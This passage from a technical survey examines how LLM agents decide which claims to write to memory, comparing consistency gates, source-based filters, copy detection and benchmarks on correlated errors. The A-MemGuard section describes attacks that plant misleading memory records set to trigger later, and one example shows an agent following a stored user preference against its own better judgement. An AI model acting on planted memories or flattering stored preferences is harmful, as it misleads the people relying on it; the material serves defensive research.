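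Each agent now has a perfectly coherent set of reasons, all of which may be true. The agents go wrong by treating the remaining reasons as a fair sample of the evidence. They could avoid this mistake by keeping a count of the reasons they received on each side, which would take almost no memory and would show them that the evidence had been nearly balanced.

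## Checking a claim before writing it to agent memory

The agents in those simulations held their beliefs as a few probabilities, so they could calculate how coherent the beliefs were. A working agent stores sentences, and its gate has to accept or reject each new claim quickly, usually with the help of a language model, so designers have built simpler checks. Some of these checks keep false claims out, but in the published tests of consistency checks, the gate compared each claim with a correct source text or with a store that was already mostly correct.

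### What current gates check

*Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (Tzitzikas, Ntarmos et al., 2026), the joint statement of the November 2026 Olympia summit, gives a formal version of the contradiction test. The agent keeps its factual memory in a knowledge graph, a set of facts such as "north bridge, has status, open". An ontology lists the kinds of things and relations the graph may contain, and rules such as "a bridge has only one status at a time". The agent accepts an update only if the updated graph is consistent with the ontology.

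This prevents the delivery agent from storing both "open" and "closed". But the rule constrains only the result, so the agent can satisfy it by either refusing the new claim or deleting the old one. According to the statement, consistency "does not establish factual correctness", and agents should record the source and time of every item and look for fresh evidence when they have little confidence in an item.

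The classic version of belief revision theory, from 1985, includes a Success postulate, which requires that an agent always believe a new claim after revising its beliefs by it. Park (2026), in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, built a memory that follows this postulate. When a claim arrives, the system stores it as a new version, links it to the version it replaces, and moves a "current" label from the old version to the new one. The old version stays in an archive. The system therefore admits every claim it revises by and resolves each conflict in favor of the newest claim.

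Park proves that the memory stays consistent, but the proof treats any two different simple facts as logically independent. "North bridge, has status, open" and "north bridge, has status, closed" are different facts, so they don't contradict each other in the formal system. The agent has to notice the clash and choose which item to revise. If it misses the clash, both claims remain current and the proof still holds. The system also passed all 49 of Park's tests of the postulates, which shows that it follows the rules of revision but not that its beliefs are true. It declined 97.5% of 446 unanswerable questions, and Park credits the design for this because the graph contains no fabricated information. The postulates can't guarantee that the graph is free of fabrication, because a fabricated claim would enter in the same way as a true one.

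Other gates score a claim's usefulness. A-MAC, the system of Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, adds up five weighted scores:

- how useful the claim is likely to be, as rated by a language model
- how well the conversation supports it
- how different it is from the stored claims
- how recent it is
- whether it is a lasting kind of fact, such as a preference, or a passing one, such as a mood

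The system admits a claim if the total reaches a threshold it learns from labelled examples. On the test conversations it admitted 97.2% of the claims labelled as worth keeping, but these made up only 41.7% of everything it admitted. The labels seem to mark what later tasks needed, so the other 58.3% were not necessarily false.

A-MAC measures support by the longest sequence of words that the claim shares with a passage in the conversation. This is a weak test of truth. "The north bridge is open" shares four of its five words, in order, with "the north bridge is closed", so it would score 0.8 out of 1. Removing the support score lowered A-MAC's overall accuracy measure only from 0.583 to 0.568, whereas removing the score for the kind of fact lowered it to 0.476.

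*SAGE* (Wang, Brahma and Henao, 2026) describes a gate that checks new claims for novelty. It represents each claim as a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together, and estimates how crowded the region around a new claim is. The system adds clearly novel claims, ignores clearly redundant ones, and uses a language model only for the uncertain cases. With GPT-4o-mini, this cut the cost of adding memories by a factor of 3.4. But novelty is nearly the opposite of fit. The gate would admit an invented claim about an unfamiliar subject, yet might treat a report that the bridge has reopened as redundant because it closely resembles the stored claim that the bridge is closed.

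A gate can also use information about a claim's source. Zahn and Chana (2026) tested a gate that combines the source's reputation and reliability with novelty in *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*. They gave it 10 correct facts from reputable sources and 40 misleading ones from disreputable sources. It admitted all the correct facts and two to four of the misleading ones, and a model using the store then answered every question correctly. Without the gate, the model was right 13.3% of the time. Because the test was designed so that reputation matched truth, it shows how much a good reputation score can help, but not how to obtain one.

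### How ConsistencyGate works

The gate of Zhang and Li is the best direct test of checking support before storing a claim. It works as follows:

1. The agent's model extracts a candidate claim from a passage.
2. The gate shows a language model the claim and some context. It asks how strongly the context supports the claim, from 0 (unsupported or contradicted) through 0.5 (ambiguous) to 1 (fully supported), and tells the model not to use outside knowledge.
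3. The gate asks the same question $K$ times, normally five, and gets scores $s_1,\dots,s_K$.
4. It takes the average, $\hat p=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k s_k$.
5. It admits the claim if $\hat p$ is at least 0.7.

If the scores for "the north bridge is closed" are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the average is 0.76 and the system writes the claim to memory.

Repeating the rating adds little. For Qwen2.5-32B, raising $K$ from one to ten increased the share of admitted claims that were correct from 93.1% to 94.4% on synthetic text, using a threshold that varied with how full the memory was. Averaging several ratings from one model can reduce random variation, but if the model misreads the passage once, it will probably misread it each time.

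### What the gate kept out

Zhang and Li used three sets of test claims, each half true and half false. The synthetic set came from five short passages, such as a recipe and a spacecraft's mission log. The other two, LoCoMo-Contam and MSC-Contam, used real long-term conversations. A model made each false claim in these two sets by changing one detail in a true statement, such as turning "Caroline moved from Sweden 4 years ago" into a claim that she moved from Germany. LoCoMo-Contam has 50 such pairs, and MSC-Contam has 41. Without a gate, contamination was 50% on all three sets.

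The contamination and true admission rates below are Zhang and Li's. The false admission rates follow from them and the number of pairs.

| Model | Synthetic: contamination | LoCoMo-Contam: contamination | True claims admitted | False claims admitted | MSC-Contam: contamination | True claims admitted | False claims admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.2% | 34.1% | 58% | 30% | 36.7% | 93% | 54% |
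| Gemma4-31B | 3.4% | 18.9% | 60% | 14% | 26.9% | 93% | 34% |
| Llama4-Scout | 14.0% | 29.7% | 52% | 22% | 40.0% | 95% | 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.2% | 19.0% | 68% | 16% | 32.1% | 93% | 44% |

The threshold for Gemma and Scout rose from 0.4 to 0.8 as the memory filled, so the differences between models are partly due to the threshold. Scout's contamination on the synthetic set fell to 0.3% with the fixed threshold of 0.7.

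The synthetic results are close to perfect because the task was easy. The passages were short and unambiguous, and some false claims had a contradicting clause added at the end. In the first row, the same Qwen model that wrote the false claims also judged them. Zhang and Li treat these figures as an upper limit on performance.

The gate was much less effective on the conversations. With Qwen, admission had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 on LoCoMo-Contam and 1.7 on MSC-Contam, so it was weaker evidence than one report from the unreliable drivers, whose ratio was 3. A gate that admitted claims at random left more contamination (47.7% and 49.3%), so ConsistencyGate did respond to the content of the claims. It also rejected 42% of the true claims on LoCoMo-Contam. This didn't harm later answers in the test, because the correct facts were already in the store, but an agent in use would lose the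 true claims that the gate rejected.

Some of the false admissions may not be real errors. Zhang and Li labelled a claim false if it came from an altered message, but the agent sometimes extracted a claim that left out the altered detail. One such claim was "Melanie is into pottery", which the stored memories supported. The gate admitted it, and the scoring counted it as a mistake.

### Support from a source and support from memory

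ConsistencyGate tests a claim against its source only on the synthetic set, where the context is the passage the claim is supposed to come from. There it catches the error when a model reads "2012" and writes "2015", regardless of what the agent already believes.

In the conversation tests, the gate searches the store for context. The agent first processed the whole conversation. The testers then put the correct version of every test claim directly into the store, bypassing the gate, before presenting the true and altered messages. The gate's search could therefore find the correct version of the claim it was checking.

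This makes the loss of true claims harder to explain. Zhang and Li attribute it to facts that the conversations state indirectly or spread over many messages, but the testers had added each correct fact as a single explicit sentence, which should have been easy for the gate to match. Perhaps the search often failed to retrieve that sentence, or the agent extracted a differently worded claim. In one example, the gate gave "Calvin went to a car show with his dad" a score of 0 after comparing it with a long sentence about someone else's interest in engineering.

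### If the store had held the false versions

Zhang and Li did not test the gate with a store full of errors, but we can roughly estimate from their figures what would happen.

Suppose the testers had added "Caroline moved from Germany" instead of "Caroline moved from Sweden". The gate scores how well a claim matches the retrieved text, and its instructions don't depend on which one is true. The altered message would now match and the true one would conflict. If the gate recognises matches as well here as in the original case, the two admission rates swap. With Qwen on LoCoMo-Contam, it would admit 58% of the false claims and 30% of the true ones, and contamination would be 66%, which is worse than with no gate.

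Now suppose that a share $e$ of the relevant stored facts is wrong. Let $t$ be the rate at which the gate admits claims that match the store, and $f$ the rate at which it admits claims that conflict with it. With equal numbers of true and false candidates, contamination is

$$\frac{(1-e)f+et}{t+f}$$

| Share of relevant stored facts that are wrong | Contamination, LoCoMo-Contam | Contamination, MSC-Contam |
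|---|---|---|
| 0% (the case tested) | 34% | 37% |
| 20% | 40% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 58% |
| 100% | 66% | 63% |

The gate helps only while more than half of the relevant stored facts are right. Below that point, it systematically admits false claims over true ones, even though it is working as designed.

The real outcome might be less extreme, because the store would still contain other memories from the conversation and the search might retrieve the original remark about Sweden. An altered detail could also conflict with something else Caroline had said. But an agent that has relied on a false belief for weeks may have stored several claims derived from it, and those claims would also match it.

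### Comparing memories before using them

A-MemGuard applies a consistency check when the agent reads its memory. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, designed it to protect agents from people who plant misleading records, which may look harmless until a particular situation arises. For each new task, the system takes these steps:

1. It retrieves several related memories, normally four.
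2. For each memory separately, the model explains how that memory bears on the task. The system reduces the explanation to a chain of entities and relations.
3. It compares the chains and discards any memory whose chain differs too much from the others.
4. It stores the discarded chain in a separate memory of "lessons".
5. Before acting, it compares the agent's plan with those lessons and asks the agent to reconsider if the plan resembles one.

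The paper's main reported result is that attacks succeeded over 95% less often. That figure is for the first stage of an attack on an agent that handles health records, where the success rate fell from 100% to about 2% or less. The share of attacks that corrupted the final result fell from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and the retrieval method. On a question-answering agent, the final success rate fell less, from 28–54% to 18–43%. When the planted material arrived through ordinary conversation, the success rate fell from about two thirds to about one quarter.

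These reductions are useful, but the check sometimes considerably lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks. With one configuration, the health-records agent's accuracy on these tasks fell from 83.0% to 71.3%. In several other configurations, accuracy rose.

The design assumes that most stored records are sound, and a simplified majority vote shows why this matters. If 20% of the relevant records are wrong, independently of one another, the chance that most of the retrieved records are wrong is 2.7% with four records and 1.0% with eight. If 60% are wrong, the chance is 48% with four and 59% with eight, so retrieving more records makes the vote worse. Wei and colleagues found that retrieving eight records instead of two reduced the attack's final success rate on the health-records agent from 42% to 4%, as we would expect in a store where few records are bad.

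Honest mistakes may be harder to catch than planted ones. Wei and colleagues say their check works because harmful and harmless records lead to reasoning with very different structures, which overlap by less than 1% on average. But an outdated record that the north bridge is closed leads to reasoning with the same structure as a current one. When Li and colleagues used the check to screen unreliable reports before writing them to memory, it rejected at most 18% of the false claims with any of four models.

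### When corrections arrive and the false belief stays

An agent can recover from a false starting belief if it receives good evidence and uses it. In several studies from 2026, agents either didn't receive good evidence or didn't use it.

In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents learned to build towers in a simulated world and kept notes in memory files. One of the weakest builders had written that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them to stack them instead. The researchers erased every mention of this belief, and the agent's towers became significantly taller. This is good evidence that the notes had made the agent build worse, though it comes from only one agent.

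*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a belief can stop an agent from collecting evidence against it. An agent whose requests to an online service time out may store "the service has failed" when the service was only limiting the number of requests. The agent then stops using the service and never sees it working. Similarly, a delivery agent that believes the north bridge is closed sends no vans there, so no driver reports crossing it. In both cases, a gate has no contrary evidence to admit.

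An agent can also keep a claim that its observations contradict. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose memory placed it in the bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. Its observation showed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. The next update corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot, which remained through further updates even though the agent repeatedly observed that the pot was empty. The claim eventually became vague and disappeared without the agent ever recording a correction, and the location meanwhile became wrong again.

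A stored memory can lead an agent to give the wrong answer even after it has recognised the right one. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memories had led it to associate the word "Tuesday" with doubling. The agent correctly worked out that the answer to a problem was 61, then doubled it and answered 122. In an example from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), an agent acknowledged that one model was better at summarising financial reports but recommended another, because a stored memory recorded that the user generally preferred it. These individual cases show that the failure occurs, but not how often.

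However, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested whether models update their initial beliefs less than experimental results warrant, and found that they did not. New data seemed to overwrite most of the initial belief at the first step. Language models therefore do not always resist revising their beliefs. But the task was to choose experiments and learn from their results, which differs from deciding whether to rewrite a stored note.

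Refusing a correction is harmful because a true claim can help even when the false one stays in the store. Li and colleagues looked at answers from stores that held exactly one false claim relevant to the question. In 160 trials where the store also held a true claim, the model gave only the false answer 15% of the time and both answers 29% of the time. Without the true claim, it repeated the false one almost every time. When three or more false claims accompanied one true claim, the model gave only the false answer 42% of the time.

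### The order of arrival

When two claims conflict, a pure contradiction test admits the one that arrives first and rejects the other. Other rules give different results, as the table shows for two unsourced claims about the north bridge, one true and one false.

| Rule | False claim arrives first | True claim arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a claim that contradicts the store | Believes the false claim | Believes the true claim |
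| Let the newest claim replace the old one | Believes the true claim | Believes the false claim |
| Keep both | Undecided | Undecided |

Refusing new claims is the better rule if the store is more accurate than the incoming reports, while replacing old claims is better if the reports are more accurate or the bridge has opened or closed since the old claim was stored. The agent cannot tell which situation it is in by checking whether the claims are consistent.

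The order in which records arrive also affects which evidence a memory with limited space keeps. *RoutePrism* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on the same records in forward and reverse order, leaving their dates and contents unchanged. One system groups similar records and keeps the last to arrive in each group. Reversing the order changed almost all the records it kept and raised accuracy on 63 questions by 44 percentage points.

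They then examined cases where changing the order had removed the only record that supported the correct answer. They either put that record back or, as a control, inserted another record from the same conversation that did not support the answer.

| How the memory chooses records | Accuracy with the supporting record | Without it | After restoring it | With another record instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
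| Keeps the last of each group of similar records | 87.5% | 21.0% | 88.1% | 28.0% |
| Keeps the three most recent records | 94.0% | 26.9% | 91.7% | 16.7% |

The control makes this convincing, because the prompts had the same length and number of records and differed in only one record. The experiment shows that an agent can lose its only good evidence through an accident of timing. A later false claim would then contradict nothing in the agent's memory, though the experiment did not test false claims.

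The order of evidence may affect a language model's conclusions even when the model sees all of it. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave models the same observations in different orders and found that they could reach different conclusions. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, always ended in the same state. So a gate that uses a language model to weigh a claim against stored evidence may decide differently if the order of that evidence changes.

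### Keeping the question open

An agent doesn't have to settle a contradiction as soon as it arises. BeliefMem, the system of Liao and colleagues, stores rival conclusions side by side with a probability for each. The agent sees all of them when it retrieves the topic, so it has a reason to try the apparently broken service again. When new evidence supports a conclusion with probability $p$, the system updates it to

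$$p'=\min\{1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),\ 0.99\}$$

where $\Delta$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the evidence. If "the north bridge is closed" starts at 40% and three reports of strength 0.3 arrive, it rises to 58%, 71% and 79%. The upper limit of 99% leaves some room for doubt.

The update treats every supporting report as fresh evidence, so three copies of one driver's message raise the probability as much as three independent reports would. A report that is equally likely whether the bridge is open or closed should leave the probability unchanged, but the update raises it unless the system gives the report a strength of zero. Liao and colleagues say that the numbers are measures of support, not true posterior probabilities. BeliefMem had the best average performance on their two benchmarks, so keeping alternatives can be useful even with rough numbers.

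A better rule for updating beliefs may not help much without information about how reliable the evidence is. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) compared Bayesian updating with always accepting the latest claim. On three long conversations the two did equally well, because the conversations rarely contained contradictory and unreliable evidence. On a test with many contradictions and outdated claims, Bayesian updating did much better, but only when the system had an estimate of each observation's reliability. It based this estimate on wording, such as whether the speaker sounded certain. Confident speakers can be wrong, so this signal would fail in some settings.

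An agent can also keep using the result of a check after it stores a claim. *MemGuard* (2026), a different system from A-MemGuard, uses a verifier to judge each attempt at a task and saves the verifier's verdict and confidence with the resulting memory. The agent later uses them to decide which memories to retrieve, merge or retire. MemGuard outperformed the strongest rival memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the verifier only as an initial filter also helped, but less. The benchmarks measured success at tasks such as fixing software and using websites, not how many false claims remained in memory.

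## When agents repeat one another

BeliefMem would count three copies of one driver's message as three reports. This mistake is easier to make when several agents write to one store, because each copy then arrives under a different agent's name. Agreement makes a claim more probable if the reports are conditionally independent and each has some credibility. Reports from agents that share messages, tools, training and memory often aren't conditionally independent, so a gate that counts agreeing reports has to estimate how many separate sources they came from.

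### Ways to agree without new evidence

Suppose a delivery company runs nine agents with a shared store, and all nine submit the claim "the north bridge is closed". They may all have read the same driver's message, called the same faulty traffic service, or worked from a prompt that mentioned a closure. If they run on similar models, they may have misread the same blurred photograph in the same way. Or the first agent may have stored the claim, and the other eight may have found it in the store and restated it.

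Software can log messages, prompts, tool calls and reads from the store, so a designer can look for most of these links, but the logs don't show shared training. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* warns that a system that ignores such links between models can reach a wrong answer with high confidence.

### The effective number of sources

A formula from survey statistics, which Leslie Kish published in 1965, converts a group of correlated sources into an equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose there are $n$ sources whose errors all have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always err together. The average of the $n$ errors then has a variance of

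$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+(n-1)\rho\right)$$

The average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent errors would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. The two are equal when

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

| Number of sources | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.44 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.2 | 1 |

At a correlation of $\rho = 0.44$, nine sources provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, since the effective number of independent sources can never exceed $1/\rho$, or about 2.3.

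These figures are realistic for language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When the task was to choose the better of two replies, the correlation was 0.44 and the equivalent number of independent judges was 1.99.

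The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. In a simulation where the models made the same kinds of errors independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. We can check the effective number against the 9.1%. Two independent judges who are each right 68% of the time, and who split their mistakes evenly between the two wrong answers, would be wrong in about 10% of the cases where they agree.

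Hard questions explain only some of the correlation. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.456.

The effective number measures how reliable an average of the reports is, but a gate often acts on unanimous agreement, which can be weaker evidence than that number implies. Suppose the nine delivery agents are each as reliable as the drivers who reported a closure on 60% of closed days and 20% of open ones. On 44% of days, all nine repeat one equally reliable traffic bulletin, and on other days they judge independently. Their errors have a correlation of 0.44, so they count as two sources. Two independent reports of a closure would raise its probability from 10% to 50%. But when all nine agents report a closure, they are almost certainly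 repeating the bulletin, so their agreement raises the probability to only 25%, the same as one report would.

### Different models with the same mistakes

Kohli's results suggest that using models from different developers helps little. Pairs of models from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, and pairs from different families 0.39. The most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

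*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same thing on a larger scale. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. It also found that, on one leaderboard, models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Larger and more accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when their developers and designs differed. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of those mistakes in common.

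Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how these two effects combine. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, they both accept a false claim at the rate

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Making models more accurate can reduce shared errors more than making them more diverse. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate to 10%, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to 4.2%.

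Measurements by Gorbett and colleagues on 15 models and five datasets are consistent with this. They used two methods to read the models' judgements from their activations. With the first, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, the correlation also fell, but the rate of shared false acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

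They also measured how many of these shared errors a contradiction test could expose. They showed each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, both have made a mistake, and we can tell without knowing the right answer. If both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and look like agreement on the truth. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, the test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers, depending on the dataset. A gate that requires confirmation from a second model and then checks for contradictions would miss the rest.

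### Inferring copying from shared mistakes

Teachers suspect copying when two students give the same strange wrong answer. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) turns this reasoning into a calculation for websites that copy from one another without saying so. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that an independent source gets an item wrong, $n$ the number of possible wrong values, and $c$ the share of a copier's values that it copies. Each item that two sources both report has a likelihood ratio for copying. The last column uses $\varepsilon = 20\%$, $n = 10$ and $c = 80\%$.

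| What the two sources report | Likelihood ratio for copying | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same true value | $1+c\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ | 1.2 |
| The same false value | $1-c+cn/\varepsilon$ | 40 |
| Different values | $1-c$ | 0.2 |

Agreement on a true value is weak evidence of copying because accurate sources agree on it anyway. A shared false value is stronger evidence, since two independent sources rarely choose the same false value out of ten.

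Suppose two traffic feeds each give one cause for the delay at each of ten junctions. They agree on seven, and the prior odds that one copies the other are 1 to 4. If all seven shared causes are true, the probability of copying is under 1%. If two of the seven are false, it is about 89%.

This calculation requires knowing which values are true, which a vote can't reliably establish without knowing who copied. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate the probability of copying, give probable copies less weight in the vote, use the result to revise their estimates, and repeat. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Two copied from a third that was wrong about three researchers, so a simple vote gets those three wrong. The method corrected two of them by discounting the copies, and the third when it also gave more weight to accurate sources. It initially estimated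 an 87% chance of copying between two independent sources that agreed on three employers. The estimate fell to 18% once the method classified those three answers as true.

With language models, the method could mistake shared training for copying. For a gate this may not matter much, since the second report deserves less weight either way. A more serious problem is that the method needs many items on which to compare two sources, and a gate may have only a few. The method also works less well when there are few possible false values. With two instead of ten, a shared mistake has a likelihood ratio of about 8.

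### Adding a record of where memories came from

An agent's software can record some of the links that Dong and colleagues had to infer. Correlation-Aware Memory Arbitration (CAMA), the method of Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Majority*, combines recorded lineage with inference when an agent reads from a shared store:

1. The system retrieves ten memories relevant to a question.
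2. A trained network estimates which memories rest on the same underlying evidence. It uses the question, the text of the memories and any recorded links between them.
3. The system averages the support for each answer *within* each piece of evidence, so that extra copies add nothing, and then combines the pieces according to how reliable they seem.
4. If it has too little independent evidence, it searches again in different words or follows a recorded link back to an earlier memory. It may do this up to three times.

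CAMA calculates another effective number to decide whether it has enough evidence. If $p_j$ is the share of piece $j$ in the evidence present, the number is $1/\sum_j p_j^2$. Suppose eight of the ten memories derive from one traffic bulletin saying the north bridge is closed, and two from one camera showing it open. The bulletin and the camera each have a share of one half, so the effective number is 2. A simple vote would favour the bulletin by eight to two, but CAMA would weigh the bulletin against the camera.

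Lin and colleagues tested CAMA on questions where correlated memories outnumbered those supporting the right answer. On one benchmark, CAMA answered 71.2% of these questions correctly, compared with 33.5% for majority voting and 60.7% for the best competing method. Its accuracy fell to 63.4% when the recorded links weren't used to guide grouping, and to 48.2% when there was no grouping.

So recorded lineage helped, but inference helped more. The test may overstate how well both work, because the researchers made the correlated memories by paraphrasing and summarising, and kept the links. In ordinary use, many links would be missing. CAMA also leaves the false memory in the store, where any agent that reads without CAMA can still retrieve it.

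### Sending doubtful agreement to a person

*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) describes GovMem, a system that applies a similar idea before anything enters the store. GovMem gathers similar observations into one candidate claim and groups observations that share a prompt, a tool, earlier context or a parent event, so that they don't count as separate votes. It then looks for evidence against the claim and checks whether the claim applies beyond the case it came from, before admitting it, rejecting it or sending it to a person.

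Qi and colleagues measure "false promotion", the share of admitted claims that should have stayed out, which is the contamination rate and not the false admission rate. In synthetic tests, this rate was 59.7% for a rule that relied on repetition and 4.0% for GovMem. GovMem still admitted 96% of the good claims and sent 15% of all candidates to a person. The tests contained the same kinds of copied and outdated claims that GovMem is designed to detect, so they show that the mechanism works when its information is good.

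The researchers also tested it on 120 human-labelled candidate claims from real records of their own project. "Source and scope" is a simpler rule that considers a claim's sources and where the claim applies.

| Rule | Contamination | Good claims admitted | Candidates sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit what recurs | 44.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Source and scope | 37.1% | 98.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 9.7% | 97.0% | 37.5% |
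| Send all correlated claims to a person | 3.3% | 88.1% | 49.2% |
| GovMem | 3.2% | 44.8% | 69.2% |

GovMem's contamination is low because it admitted only 31 claims, one of them bad. The rule that sends every correlated claim to a person did just as well on contamination, admitted almost twice as many good claims and needed less human work. On the 35 claims held back for a final test, GovMem's contamination was 11.1%, with a very wide margin of error.

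The labels also favour rules that check for dependence. Reviewers could label a claim safe to store only if its support was independent or someone had explicitly verified it. They could therefore label a true claim unsafe if two agents had copied it from one source, so the contamination rate can include true claims as well as false ones.

The last test used records from two outside coding agents. Two reviewers examined 133 candidate claims and found none safe to store automatically, rejecting 114 and marking 19 for further review. The rejected claims included all 11 that had passed an earlier verification check. Their supposed verification was usually routine output from testing software, a file listing or the agent's account of its own debugging. The researchers chose the 133 claims as high-impact cases and already suspected 72 of them, so they are not a fair sample. Before settling their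 differences, the reviewers agreed on only 59% of the labels, though they never both called a claim safe.

### The Correlated Promotion Benchmark

Li and colleagues built the Correlated Promotion Benchmark to see what happens after a claim enters a shared store. In its main part, six agents work together for six rounds. In each round, some agents receive short documents, read the store and propose claims, and an admission rule determines which claims are stored. At the end, a separate model answers a question using only the store. The documents contain invented facts, such as the name of a new county board chief, so the agents cannot know the answers from training, and the researchers know which claims are true and which documents are copies.

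The researchers ran 100 such trials with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. In some, two agents received conflicting documents, and an official record settled the matter two rounds later. In others, one agent received a claim together with a copy or an independent confirmation of it. They compared eight admission rules:

- Store nothing.
- Store everything.
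- Majority vote, which admits a claim if a cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it.
- A language model as judge.
- The source-type rule, which admits a recent claim from an authoritative type of document, such as an official register, if nothing contradicts it.
- Two sources, which merges near-duplicates and then requires two separate supporting sources.
- The copy-detection method of Dong and colleagues.
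- The rule from Qi and colleagues' tests that sends correlated claims for review.

The last three rules produced identical decisions with three of the models and similar ones with Claude, so the table shows only one of them, the two-source rule. Each range covers all four models.

| Rule | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | Trials with a false final answer | Right answers, where a true one existed |
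|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Language model as judge | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Source type | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |
| Two sources | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |

The final answers were so often false because the answering model could draw only on the store, and it repeated a lone false claim 97 to 99% of the time. None of the 1,695 false claims that entered the stores was corrected, because no rule used the available options to contest or replace a stored claim.

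The two-source rule admits a larger share of false claims than of true ones, so admission is evidence against a claim, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.4 for Qwen. The mix of trials explains much of this. The rule stored nothing in the 60 basic trials with any model. Of the other 40 trials, ten included independent confirmation of a true claim, and twenty included a reworded copy of a false claim, which the rule often wrongly counted as a second source. A different mix would change the ratio, but the rule would still reject most true claims that have only one source.

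Consistency checks did little to keep out false claims. A-MemGuard's check rejected between 0 and 18% of them because nearly all arrived with a document that supported them. With Claude, it rejected about a third of the true claims and none of the false ones. Mem0, a memory system that merges similar records, removed many duplicates, mostly by merging false claims into false claims already in the store, but final answers were false about as often as before.

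Only the source-type rule kept false answers rare with every model while still answering most questions. It relied on each document's label. It never stored a reworded copy of a false claim when the copy was labelled "web text", but when the copy was labelled as a register document, the final answer was false in 70% of trials. The rule also gave no right answers in the trials where a later document depended on a background fact that came first.

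A second part of the benchmark compares rules on 400 fixed cases drawn mostly from fact-checking datasets. In these cases, the correct action is to admit a supported claim only if it has two independent sources. The best hand-written rule chose the correct action 37% of the time, while two simple trained classifiers did so about 65% of the time. The evidence therefore contained signs of dependence that the rules missed. However, these scores measure agreement with the two-source standard, not whether the admitted claims are true.

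### What perfect knowledge of copying would add

To find out how much the two-source rule could gain from better detection of copies, Li and colleagues gave it the true record of which documents were copies, which no real system would have. They then varied the form of the second document and the truth of the claim separately. Each cell gives the share of trials in which the rule stored the claim, first when the claim was false and then when it was true.

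| Rule | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 90%, 95% | 95%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Language model as judge | 55%, 50% | 57%, 55% | 80%, 93% |
| Source type | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 95%, 100% |
| Two sources | 0%, 0% | 72%, 100% | 90%, 100% |
| Two sources, with perfect knowledge of copying | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 95%, 90% |

Perfect knowledge stopped the reworded copies. A version that used another model to recognise paraphrases came close, storing 10% of the false ones. But knowing which documents were copies did not help separate true claims from false ones. The rule refused true claims along with false ones when the second document was a copy, and admitted 95% of the falsehoods that had independent support. (That figure rests on 20 trials, so the difference between 95% and 90% is a single trial.)

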